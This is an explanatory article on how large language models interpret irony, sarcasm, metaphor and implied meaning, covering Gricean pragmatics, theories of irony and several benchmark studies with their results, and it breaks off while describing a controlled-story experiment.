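# How large language models interpret sarcasm, metaphor and implied meaning, and where they fail

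## What a listener needs in order to understand what is meant

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means, which often differs from the literal meaning of the words. *What's behind a P600?* (Spotorno, Cheylus and colleagues, 2013), a study of how the brain handles irony, uses two short stories about Cynthia and Léa, who sing in the same opera. In both, Cynthia tells Léa after the premiere, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." They sang beautifully to rapturous applause in one story and off key in the other.

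The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words and grammar alone convey, and it is the same in both stories. The speaker meaning is what the speaker intends the listener to understand. The two match after the good premiere, but after the bad one Cynthia means something like "that was dreadful, and we both know it". Linguists use the term pragmatic inference for working out speaker meaning from literal meaning and context. Context includes the situation, the earlier conversation, the speaker's aims and whatever the people involved know. Léa has plenty of context because she was on stage. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, must infer speaker meaning from general knowledge acquired in training and as much of the situation as someone has typed.

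### Grice's maxims

Most later work on this step either builds on the philosopher H. P. Grice or argues with him. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies without saying it, which he called an implicature. In his opening example, A asks B how a mutual friend who works in a bank is getting on, and B answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, B says only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but could be implying that he is the sort to give in to temptation or that his colleagues are treacherous. A can tell which only from what A and B already know. B can also cancel the implicature without contradiction, for instance by adding "not that he would ever steal".

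Grice's explanation starts from the observation that people who talk to one another are usually, to some degree, cooperating. His Cooperative Principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true; do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
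- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, and being brief and orderly.

Grice saw talk as one kind of rational, purposive behaviour, so his maxims are not rules of etiquette. He matched each one with something people expect of a helper outside conversation. For example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects four, not two or six. Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, they look for an explanation when a speaker departs from one.

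Speakers can depart from the maxims in several ways. A liar breaks the maxim of Quality and hopes that nobody notices. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" opts out openly. Maxims can also clash, as when a speaker cannot answer fully without guessing. Grice used the term flouting for cases where a speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice. After the bad premiere, Léa would then reason roughly like this: "We both sang off key and Cynthia knows it, so she does not believe that we were superb. She can't be trying to fool me, because I was there. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. She must want me to infer something else that she does believe, and the most obvious candidate is the opposite."

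Flouting works with the other maxims too. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave people and models a short exchange between Leslie and Jane. Leslie saw Jane with a man last night and asks her who he was. Jane replies that the latte here is unbelievable. Because the reply is so plainly irrelevant, Leslie should gather that Jane does not want to talk about him.

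Listeners may not go through Grice's steps in order. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, give the example of Mary, who says that a new novel puts her to sleep. Her listener would probably not wonder whether she literally nodded off, let alone test that reading first and reject it. The brain recordings by Spotorno and colleagues also suggest this, though not conclusively. Twenty French students read sixty such stories, and in the ironic versions one component of the brain signal rose between 280 and 400 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a sign that readers combine wording and context early. The ironic versions also set off a later response that earlier irony studies had found, so readers may still do extra processing afterwards. It is safer to treat Grice's steps as an account of what justifies an interpretation than as a description of how listeners reach it.

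### The figures of speech

In verbal irony, a speaker says something they don't believe and intends the listener to notice and recognize their real attitude. For example, after a day without a catch, one fisherman tells another that it has been really productive. Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a person or thing, usually to mock, as in "Congratulations, perfect cooking!" said about a burnt chicken, an example from *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children*. Most linguists treat sarcasm as a hurtful subset of irony, but Zeng and Li (2022) point out in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* that most computational researchers use the words interchangeably, and many datasets treat the two as one.

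A metaphor describes one thing as another so that some properties of the second carry over. In another of Hu and colleagues' items, Bob says that a firm's investors "are squirrels collecting nuts". Saving for later carries over to the investors, but having a tail and living in trees do not. To understand the metaphor, a listener has to know something about both squirrels and investors and recognize which properties fit.

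An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning is a convention of a language community. Nobody could work out from its words that "kick the bucket" means to die, so a listener has to have learned it. Some ironies become idioms over time. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, give the example "Fat chance there is of Arsenal winning the Cup", which listeners now understand by routine, without needing to detect any irony.

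Implicature is the broadest of these terms. Grice's bank remark is an implicature with no figure of speech, and he also treats irony and metaphor as implicatures, which arise from flouting the maxim of Quality. To understand an idiom, a listener mostly needs to remember its meaning, while a metaphor requires facts about the world, and irony requires knowledge of the situation and of other people's minds.

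### Echo and pretence

Grice's account of irony as saying one thing and meaning the opposite has trouble with some ordinary ironies. Wilson and Sperber imagine that John has repeatedly failed to repay Mary and has made feeble excuses. When someone asks whether he has paid yet, Mary answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." She may be ironic even though the sentence could be true and she does not mean its opposite. The account must also explain why anyone would speak so indirectly. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant that Diana has recommended to Nausicaa and Richard. After a dismal main course, Nausicaa tells Richard that the food is really succulent. Richard has tasted it, so if she only wanted him to know that it was bad, she would be telling him nothing new. Instead, she conveys an attitude, and Grice himself wrote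 in 1978 that irony is closely tied to a hostile or derogatory judgement.

On Sperber and Wilson's echo account, an ironic speaker echoes a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to her earlier self, and tacitly distances herself from it. Nausicaa echoes Diana's praise. In another example, Peter calls a party fantastic as he and Mary leave, and Mary repeats "Fantastic!" with scorn. The echoed thought can also be one that nobody has spoken, such as a hope or a general norm. Cynthia's remark would echo what every singer hopes to be able to say after a premiere.

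Clark and Gerrig, in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), proposed instead that the ironic speaker pretends to be a person with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real listener to see through the pretense. On this account, Cynthia plays a vain soprano who noticed nothing wrong, speaking to an imaginary public that would believe her. Léa recognises the act and shares the joke. Cynthia is mocking the soprano and the gullible public as much as the sentence.

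Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that the two accounts overlap so much that some theorists think them indistinguishable and others have combined them. The echo account more clearly explains why people blame by apparent praise far more often than they praise by apparent blame. Norms and hopes are mostly for good things, so a speaker can always echo them, but a negative sentence can be ironic only if somebody actually held the negative view. In Sperber and Wilson's example, a tennis player, John, reaches the semi-final. "John was certainly knocked out early" is ironic only if someone had predicted or hoped for an early exit. Experiments with human readers fit this account, since people more readily call a remark ironic when it can echo something earlier in the story.

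So both accounts depend on common ground, meaning what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. A listener who has never heard of Diana's recommendation has nothing to connect the echo to, and a listener who thinks that Nausicaa has terrible taste will not see a pretence. Both accounts also depend on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. If Nausicaa says the same sentence to Diana out of politeness, it is just as false, but it is a white lie, because she wants Diana not to find out what she thinks. When she says it to Richard, she knows that he knows the truth. A listener who cannot keep track of who knows what about whom cannot reliably tell a joke from a lie, although tone of voice and facial expression can help, and can even convey irony to a listener who does not yet know the truth.

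Mazzarella and Pouscoulous report that children's understanding of irony correlates with their success on tests of beliefs about beliefs. In one study of five-, seven- and nine-year-olds, the link held after the researchers controlled for age, memory and vocabulary. *Neural evidence that utterance-processing entails mentalizing* (2012), by Spotorno's group, found that the brain regions people use to think about other minds became active as participants understood ironic remarks. These findings are good evidence that people normally use theory of mind to understand irony, but weaker evidence that they have to. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* (2025) argues that irony is probably the clearest case for mind-reading, but that listeners sometimes settle for shallower processing when the situation favours it. A model might do so too, so the choice of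 test matters.

### What context does to the odds

A small calculation shows how much of the work context does. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that someone who liked a performance calls it "superb" with probability 0.5, and that someone who disliked it does so with probability 0.1, always ironically. The word then favours sincerity by five to one, whatever else the listener knows. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the speaker disliked the performance, after the remark, are

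odds before the remark × (0.1 ÷ 0.5).

Suppose the listener knows only that most performances go well, and puts the odds that the speaker disliked this one at 1 to 9. After the remark the odds are 0.2 to 9, which is a chance of irony of about 2%, so the listener should take the remark at face value. If the listener knows that the singers were off key, the odds might be 99 to 1 before the remark and 19.8 to 1 after it, a chance of about 95%, even though the sentence and the speaker's habits are the same. Irony becomes the more likely reading only when the prior odds of dislike exceed 5 to 1, so a vague suspicion is not enough.

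A listener can know more or less about the 0.1. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe experiments in which readers found the same statement more sarcastic from a comedian than from an English professor. In the calculation, a comedian would have a figure higher than 0.1. The calculation also leaves out the white lie and the singer who really did not notice. Prior odds alone will not distinguish these from irony, so the listener also needs to reason about who knows what, as in the restaurant example.

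Researchers have built theories on this kind of calculation, notably the Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener reasons about why a speaker chose these words over others. A related paper, *(RSA)^2* (2025), measures a language model's expectations before it sees any remark. The prompt describes a situation, such as a teacher talking to the principal about a new pupil who did badly in the entrance exam, but leaves out what the teacher said. The model then picks the likeliest of four meanings, including that the pupil is smart and that the pupil is not very clever.

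### How researchers test models

The most informative common format is multiple choice. Hu and colleagues used it to test models on seven phenomena, with 20 to 40 expert-written items each. A typical item has a story of one to three sentences, a remark and a question about what the speaker meant. The answer options include the intended meaning, the literal meaning and distractors that only share words or associations with the story, so a wrong answer helps identify the kind of mistake. Choosing the literal meaning when the speaker meant something else is a literal error. The researchers tested the models zero-shot, with instructions but no worked examples. They counted an item as correct if the model gave the right answer number the highest probability, and they shuffled the options into five orders because a model may be biased towards one of the numbers.

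In a simpler format, the model chooses a label, such as ironic or not ironic. This format also covers implicature, as when Juan answers a party invitation with "I have to work" and the model has to decide whether he means yes or no. Labels make it possible to test models on thousands of real posts, but a model can choose the right label with a poor understanding of the remark. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* makes this point about two studies in which autistic participants correctly told ironic remarks from literal ones. The ironic remarks clashed with the story and were spoken in a marked tone of voice, so participants could identify them by rejecting the literal reading, without working out what the speaker meant. A model could take the same shortcut. Finding irony or a hidden meaning in a sincere remark is a false alarm.

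Asking a model to explain in its own words what a remark means prevents that shortcut, but the answers are hard to score. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) compares models' explanations with the post author's own statement of the intended meaning, using cosine similarity, a measure of how similar two texts are once software has turned them into lists of numbers. The explanations were consistently close to the literal wording of the posts, which the paper treats as a sign that the model relies on literal meaning. That conclusion seems too quick, because an explanation of why "clean driver" is ironic will naturally repeat the phrase, so even a good explanation may score as literal. Human graders avoid this problem but cost more.

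Scores mean little without the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing. It is 25% with four options, 20% with five and 50% with two equally common labels. Labels on real posts are rarely so balanced. If 10 posts in 100 are sarcastic, a program that always answers "not sarcastic" is right 90% of the time without detecting any sarcasm. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of posts given a label that actually belong to it, and recall is the share of posts belonging to a label that were given it. The program that always answers "not sarcastic" gets an F1 of about 0.95 on the sincere posts and 0 on the sarcastic ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Tossing a coin gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40 on the same posts and 0.50 on a balanced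 set, so a macro-F1 figure is hard to judge without knowing the mix of labels.

The other point of comparison is the human baseline, the score people get on the same items, which is seldom 100%. Hu and colleagues note that their "correct" answers are correct only by a normative standard, and that people vary widely in how they use non-literal language. Test conditions can also differ. The original instructions told people to answer as quickly as possible, but the models' version dropped that line, so the human scores may understate what people can do with more time. For real posts, the labels may be unreliable. Many datasets take them from hashtags such as #sarcasm that people add to their own posts, and Zeng and Li cite an analysis in which, in the worst case, trained linguists found only 16% of the posts with that tag unambiguously sarcastic.

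Who the human judges are also matters. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers use human judges for humour and irony, cites work in which perceptions of irony varied by generation and nationality, even among speakers of the same language. A baseline from twenty students at one university may therefore not apply to people of other ages or nationalities.

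## What happens when context is removed, changed or made longer

Human readers also struggle to recognise irony from the words alone. In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) measured how often this happens. They collected 3,020 comments from six Reddit forums, mostly about politics and religion, and three university students marked each sentence as ironic or not. A student who could not tell from the comment alone could ask for the rest of the discussion, the web page under discussion or the author's earlier comments, but had to guess first so that the researchers could compare judgements before and after seeing the context.

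On average the students asked for more context on 30% of the comments, though one asked on only 12% and another on 56%. All three asked about a comment that congratulated the US senator Ted Cruz on a "talkathon" which had supposedly made the Republicans look sane. The comment looked sincere because it appeared in a forum for conservatives and Cruz is a conservative. But its author's earlier comments repeatedly disparaged Cruz, and all three students settled on irony. When at least one student ended up calling a comment ironic, the odds that somebody had asked for context were about four and a half times as high as for other comments.

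The extra information changed the students' judgments in 489 of 1,948 cases, roughly a quarter. In 383 of those, they switched from ironic to sincere. So when a lack of context affected these readers' judgments, it usually made them see irony that they later decided wasn't there.

The researchers also trained a simple program on the same comments, using only their words and punctuation. Its strongest signs of irony were the exclamation mark, "yeah", "guys", "oh" and "shocked", and it reached an F1 of only 0.38 on the ironic comments. The odds of a mistake were about 2.6 times as high on comments for which a student had wanted context, even after controlling for whether the comment was ironic. The program never received any context, so this does not prove that context would have fixed its mistakes, and the "probably" in the title is fair. The labels are also unreliable. The students' agreement,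 corrected for chance, was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the labels reflect what readers concluded, which may differ from what the commenters meant.

Some of the missing context is general knowledge, which a stranger or a language model may well have. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, had two experts sort 1,000 ironic tweets by where the clash between words and situation appears. In 38.7%, the tweet itself contained both sides, as when someone calls pictures of a person holding dead animals "so flattering". In the other 61.3%, the reader had to supply one side. Knowing something about Detroit is enough to understand "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)", but "You are such a nice friend!!!" requires knowing what the friend did, which general knowledge can't supply. The experts did not count these two kinds separately, so 61.3% is an upper limit on the share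 of tweets that an outsider could not understand.

### Taking the story away

The clearest early experiment on removing context used test items now known as PragMega, which psychologists had written to study how people differ. In *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, 776 people each spent eight hours on such tasks. Their scores fell into three clusters, according to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*. One depended on social conventions and included irony and indirect requests, another depended on how the physical world works, and the third on intonation. Differences in general intelligence did not explain the clusters. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, illustrates the role of context with someone who is asked how a party is going and answers "people are leaving". Late at night this means the party is ending, but early in the evening it means the party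 isn't very good.

Hu and colleagues gave models and people seven tasks. Five concern what a speaker meant: irony, metaphor, flouted maxims, deceit and indirect requests. In a deceit item, Henry, who has been watching television, picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells her he has been reading. In an indirect request, Nate's wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks him whether he is going out. The other two tasks are choosing the best punchline for a joke and judging whether two sentences make a coherent story.

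The results are dated, because the OpenAI models were run in October 2022. The study compared 374 people with seven models, ranging from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), to text-davinci-002, a member of the GPT-3.5 family. The three smallest models did no better than chance. Accuracy jumped among models with more than a billion parameters, and the three best models beat chance on almost every task and came close to people on some. Jokes, irony and flouted maxims were the hardest, and text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the better models went wrong, they usually chose the literal answer, as people did, though less often.

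The researchers then removed the stories from the five speaker-meaning tasks and gave thirty new participants and the three best models only the remark, the question and the answer options. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern for people and models, most on irony, followed by deceit and flouted maxims, and much less on metaphor and indirect requests.

For irony, this is partly how a good listener should behave. In the worked example about the "superb" performance, a listener who knew only that most performances go well had to take the word at face value. In one of the irony items, a father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" while his two children fight in the back seat. Without the children, the most likely explanation is that he is enjoying the drive. The test still counts the literal answer as wrong, so a lower score without the story is weak evidence against a model, provided that people's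 scores drop as much.

Even with the story removed, the answer options contained clues to it. One option for the father's remark is that he enjoys listening to his kids fighting, and another is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. A careful reader can reconstruct much of the story from these. Without these hints, scores on irony would probably have fallen even further.

Models could still interpret metaphors without context because most of what a reader needs is general knowledge. "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" means much the same with or without the information that Andrew and Bob were discussing an investment company. Models could also still interpret indirect requests, because many have become conventional. People say "I am getting cold" so often to get a window closed that the words alone suggest it. *CLASH* (2026) found no consistent evidence that tone of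 voice made up for missing context when researchers withheld earlier dialogue from the model Qwen3-Omni.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues shuffled the text of the stories. In one version they put the sentences in random order, and in the other they put all the words in random order, including those of the remark. They left the question and the options intact. The same three models still did reasonably well on most tasks, but not on metaphor.

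Shuffling the words hurt performance on metaphor even though deleting the story hardly did. Deletion left the metaphor itself intact, but shuffling broke it up, and "the investors are squirrels" means something different from "the squirrels are investors". On the other tasks, success with shuffled text suggests that a model could choose the right answer from a few telltale words, such as "fighting" near "pleasant". It does not prove that models normally work that way, since people can also piece together a jumbled story. The study did not test people on the shuffled items, though the researchers expected shuffling, at least of individual words, to make the items harder for people.

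The better models also gave more probability to the right answer on items that more people got right, most clearly for indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor. Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for this pattern. The models might have picked up a rough ability to represent what speakers believe and want from text full of such descriptions. Or they might rely on surface clues, as people may do more often than theories of pragmatics assume. The experiments could not distinguish between the two.

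Scores on such items have since risen a great deal. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) translated and adapted the metaphor, irony and joke tasks for Slovene, a language with about two million speakers. GPT-5 chose every punchline correctly, while the smaller open models scored between 42% and 78% on the same jokes when instructed in Slovene. The short items can therefore measure little further improvement in strong models, and newer tests vary the context in more demanding ways.

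### Keeping the words and changing the situation

Deleting a story removes all the context at once, so it does not show whether a model can follow a change in the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) therefore keeps the words constant and varies only the circumstances. All its sentences are questions, because people often use questions for something other than asking. A father who sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game means that she should stop and do it. When a panicked student asks classmates the same question, it conveys that the student has not done it. A teaching assistant who has just realised that the class received the wrong assignment may ask it with regret.

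To get many such cases, the researchers selected 30 questions from everyday settings and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They also listed 23 speaker aims, such as to scold, offer, insult or apologise. For each pairing of a question with an aim, GPT-4o wrote short situations in which the question would serve that aim, and what it would then imply, or declined if the pairing made no sense. Each test item gives the question, one situation and five possible meanings. One option is the question's meaning without context, and the others fit various situations. Every wrong option would be reasonable somewhere else, so a model cannot find the answer by ruling out implausible options or by matching words to the question.

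Sixty-two people then checked the items. The researchers kept the 819 on which at least four out of five judges chose the same meaning, and selected 400 hard ones from these. Twelve models answered the hard set after seeing three worked examples. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
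| GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen2.5 72B | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |
| Average human judge | 88% |

The paper's introduction reports a score of 76% for GPT-4o and calls it the best model, which conflicts with these detailed results. Asking the models to write a short explanation with their answer changed the scores by at most six points, and mostly by one or two.

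The 21-point gap between o3 and people probably overstates the difference in understanding. The researchers kept an item only if at least four of five judges agreed, so the average judge had to match the majority at least 80% of the time. They also chose the hard items partly because the judges had disagreed with the meaning that GPT-4o intended, so the set contains many items that a model had already misread. Even so, people agreed with one another on these items, so the situations contained enough information for readers to reach a common answer. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe models from late 2026.

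Unexpectedly, the mistakes involved reading too much into simple offers and requests. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage. In another, a parent who ignored a child's earlier request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. People thought the parent wanted the volume down, while a model read the question as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

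Arai and Ren call the first pattern malintent attribution and the second over-fixation on detail. In both, the model picked up the relevant words in the situation but inferred too much from them. A model whose only fault was a preference for literal readings would not make these errors, which look more like the Reddit students' false alarms. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model, rose from 41% to 73% on the full set of 819 when instructed to be charitable, to ignore details with no clear bearing on the question, or to work through the question and the situation step by step. These instructions did little for the larger models.

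The researchers also asked people to write situations for 64 pairs of a question and an aim, and had other people judge these alongside GPT-4o's. The judges rated GPT-4o's situations about as effective and as sensible as the human ones, and more often found them novel, but the human ones led more reliably to the intended meaning. For "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" used as an insult, a human writer imagined a husband asking his wife after a failed home-cooked meal, while GPT-4o imagined an adult child mocking a parent's messy dining area. So GPT-4o could write situations that give a question a new meaning, even though it misread some of the situations it was given.

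### From short stories to television dialogue

Real conversations are longer and messier than a sentence of scene-setting. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compared short items that researchers had written for the purpose with scenes from television. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language it contains:

- **Short written items (165):** the PragMega tasks, minus five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese.
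- **Brief exchanges (718):** a question and an indirect reply, such as "Are you a morning person?" and "I'm more of a night owl", which the model has to interpret as yes or no.
- **Television scenes (60):** 20 items each on humour, irony and flouted maxims, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and the sitcom *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese.

For the first two groups, language models drafted Chinese versions that kept the point of each item but changed names, idioms and cultural references, and human annotators then corrected them. The researchers chose the Chinese scenes separately, so these are not translations. They shortened each scene's background and replaced the characters' names to make the show harder to recognise, but left the dialogue almost unchanged.

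Eight models answered every item under three wordings of the instructions. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning modes or kept them to a minimum, which may have held back the stronger models. Average accuracy on English irony fell from 65.67% on the written items to 54.38% on the television ones. In both languages, all eight models had lower average scores across humour, irony and maxims on television dialogue. After the researchers allowed for model size, origin and prompt wording, the odds of a correct answer on television dialogue were about half those on the written items.

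However, the results behind these averages vary very widely. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The human results come from ten native speakers of each language, who answered only the television items.

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, written items | 61 | 66 | 68 | 59 | 66 | 58 |
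| Eight models, television | 42 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 52 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, television | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, television | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written items | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, television | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Native speakers, television | 66 | 85 | 79 | 66.5 | 90 | 91 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, scored above the native speakers on five of the six television tasks and one point below them on the sixth. It was also less accurate on television dialogue than on the written items, although its Chinese irony and maxims scores barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did slightly better on English irony from television than on the written items, 85% against 80%. Longer dialogue therefore generally lowers models' scores, but by late 2026 the better models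 can still interpret irony in it.

Over all the tasks, the four models from Chinese companies improved from 67% in English to 71% in Chinese, while the other four fell from 66% to 56%. Nearly all of that fall comes from the US company Meta's three Llama models, which were trained on relatively little text in languages other than English. Gemini, the fourth model in that group, scored about 93% in both languages. Cao and colleagues describe the pattern in these eight models and do not claim that a model's country of origin causes it.

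#### What kind of mistake?

In most tasks, the researchers labelled each wrong option by the kind of mistake it represents. They grouped the labels into four families:

- **Literal:** the model takes the remark at face value. John wins a race easily, a friend laughs and says "You are so slow!", and the model concludes that John is not a good runner.
- **Wrong-pragmatic:** the model sees that the speaker means something else but settles on the wrong thing. Bianka tells her date that she lives on the moon, and the model concludes that she is uneducated, when she simply doesn't want to give him her address.
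- **Associative:** the answer shares a topic with the story but misses the point. After the race, the friend supposedly wants to say that John needs new running shoes.
- **Non-sequitur:** the answer has nothing to do with what the speaker wanted to convey, for instance that John needs a new computer.

A literal error means that the model either made no inference beyond the words or gave that inference too little weight. A wrong-pragmatic error means that it inferred an implied meaning but got it wrong. Many associative errors would suggest that the model matches topics instead of inferring what the speaker intends.

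In the short written items, 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese were literal interpretations. Among English irony errors, 94% were literal. On television dialogue, the literal share of English irony errors fell to 54%, and the share of associative answers rose from 6% to 42%. Models that misread a longer scene often chose an answer about something else in it.

Models still made literal errors more often than the native speakers did, as the next table shows. The last column gives the approximate number of wrong answers from people, out of 200.

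| Television task | Literal share of models' errors | Literal share of people's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 38% | 21% | 68 |
| English irony | 54% | 45% | 30 |
| English maxims | 65% | 60% | 42 |
| Chinese humour | 30% | 12% | 67 |
| Chinese irony | 76% | 15% | 20 |
| Chinese maxims | 36% | 17% | 18 |

Models have a higher share of literal errors than people in every row, but the evidence is strong in only some of them. On English irony, 13 of people's roughly 30 errors were literal, and a few different answers would have closed the gap with the models. The gap on Chinese irony is much too large for a few different answers to explain, although the human figure rests on only three literal errors out of 20.

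The model column has a different problem. It pools all eight models, and the weak ones made most of the mistakes. Gemini made only 18 errors on the 180 Chinese television answers, and literal errors were not the most common type. The table therefore shows how models of very mixed quality fail, and is of little use for judging how the best ones fail.

#### How much weight the scores can bear

Each television task has 20 items per language, so one item is worth five percentage points. Gemini's lead over the native speakers on English irony, 95% against 85%, is two items. Ten students from one university cannot represent all native speakers, and Cao and colleagues left the human scores out of their statistical tests because the groups were so small. The instructions asked participants to give their first natural interpretation and not to overthink, which may have lowered their scores on the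 harder items.

Models may score higher on material they saw in training. Scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are on the internet, and for humour the right answer is the punchline from the show. Changing the names makes the scripts harder to recognise, but models could still recognise them. The PragMega items have also been public for several years, so some models may have seen them in training. If so, inflated scores on these written items would account for part of the drop from written items to television.

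In a multiple-choice test, the intended meaning is always among the options, so a model only has to recognise it. In a conversation, a listener has to come up with the meaning without being told that the remark needs interpreting. Cao and colleagues would like tests in which models have to respond to the speaker, as would Arai and Ren.

### Three reasons why a score can fall

A model may interpret an ironic remark correctly in a short story but wrongly in another version of it. The other version may lack information that anyone would need, the model may fail to use information that is there, or there may be too much text for the model to keep track of. Readers who see scores fall tend to assume that the model failed to use the information, but many comparisons cannot distinguish this from the other two explanations.

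Hu and colleagues deleted the stories from their test items and gave the stripped items to both models and people. Accuracy fell most on irony for both groups. If a model had fallen well below people on those items, it would have been missing information that was still in the words. Because people lost accuracy on the same tasks, a large part of the loss must come from the missing story.

Test items taken from television comedy probably have some of this problem too, even though they keep the scene. In one, Daniel consoles Jake after a break-up by telling him to look on the bright side, and the correct ending is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con", a convention for comics fans. Regular viewers know how much these characters love comics, but the researchers changed the names and cut the background, so a new reader had to guess it. This may be why native speakers chose the show's own punchlines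 only about two thirds of the time.

We can only tell the second explanation from the first with items that people can solve. The five-way choices in Arai and Ren's test meet this condition, since at least four out of five judges agreed on each. The situations in the test are also only a sentence or so long, which makes the third explanation unlikely. o3 misses a third of the hard items, most plausibly because it weighs the details differently from people.

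Another way to isolate the second explanation is to change only the general instructions and leave the item as it is. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, did this with five of the PragMega tasks. They put the same summary of Grice's theory before every item and asked the models to reason along those lines. GPT-4o scored below people on irony with ordinary instructions but matched them with the summary. Because the summary contained no facts about any story, the model must already have had the facts it needed.

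The summary may have raised the model's score without improving its understanding. The right answer to every irony item in PragMega is non-literal, so a text about speakers who flout maxims could help by making the model more willing to look for hidden meanings everywhere. On a test with many sincere remarks, this would lead it to see hidden meanings that aren't there. The risk is real, since Arai and Ren describe models reading an insult into an offer of help. In Cao and colleagues' test, prompts that asked about the speaker's state of mind also reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, but some errors only moved into the other families.

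The third explanation is the hardest to test with existing data. Cao and colleagues found that models were clearly less accurate on television dialogue than on written items, but the television dialogue was not only longer. It also had more speakers and turns, and different people wrote the jokes and the wrong answers. Native speakers never answered the written items, so the data can't show how much human accuracy falls between the two. The jump in associative errors suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of the scene. However, Sato and colleagues found almost no relation between prompt length and accuracy (a correlation of 0.18), though their longer prompts added theory rather than more conversation.

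A single experiment could separate the effects of removing, changing and lengthening context. It would use four versions of the story in which Cynthia tells Léa that they gave a superb performance. In the first they sang off key, in the second they sang beautifully, and the third leaves out how they sang. In the fourth they sang off key, but the story also includes twenty lines of talk about costumes and taxis. People and models would interpret Cynthia's remark in each version and also answer a plain question about whether the singers did well.

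The first version says that the singers were off key, so a model that still takes Cynthia at her word has failed to use information it was given. The second version, where the correct answer is "sincere", catches a model that calls every compliment ironic. If people and models both take the remark literally in the third version, the text no longer contains the information needed to recognize the irony. If a model succeeds on the first version and fails on the fourth, the extra length caused the failure.

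Each existing study includes some of these pieces. Hu and colleagues compared the first version with something like the third, and Arai and Ren changed the decisive fact, as in the second. None of the studies added the irrelevant lines or the plain question about the facts, which take little effort to write and would make a fall in accuracy much easier to interpret.

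## How models judge irony in controlled stories

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment much like the one with four versions of Cynthia's remark. They adapted ten short stories from *Neural evidence that utterance-processing entails mentalizing*, the brain-imaging study by Spotorno's group, and wrote 14 versions of each, 140 in all. One is nearly the same opera story, with the singers now named Amy and Cathy, and every version of it ends with Amy saying "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The other nine stories also keep the same final remark in every version. In one, a man tells his stockbroker that his purchase is a worthwhile investment, after the shares have either doubled or lost half their value.

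| Version of the opera story | Is the remark ironic? |
|---|---|
| Grade 0: an excellent performance and long applause | No |
| Grade 1: no major problems, polite applause | No |
| Grade 2: Amy sings well, Cathy goes off key in a solo, brief applause | Yes |
| Grade 3: both often sing off key, some people whisper and chuckle | Yes |
| Grade 4: Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips over a prop, some people boo and leave | Yes |
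| Grade 3 with quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however" (three versions) | Yes |
| Grade 3, and before the show Cathy predicted a superb performance | Yes |
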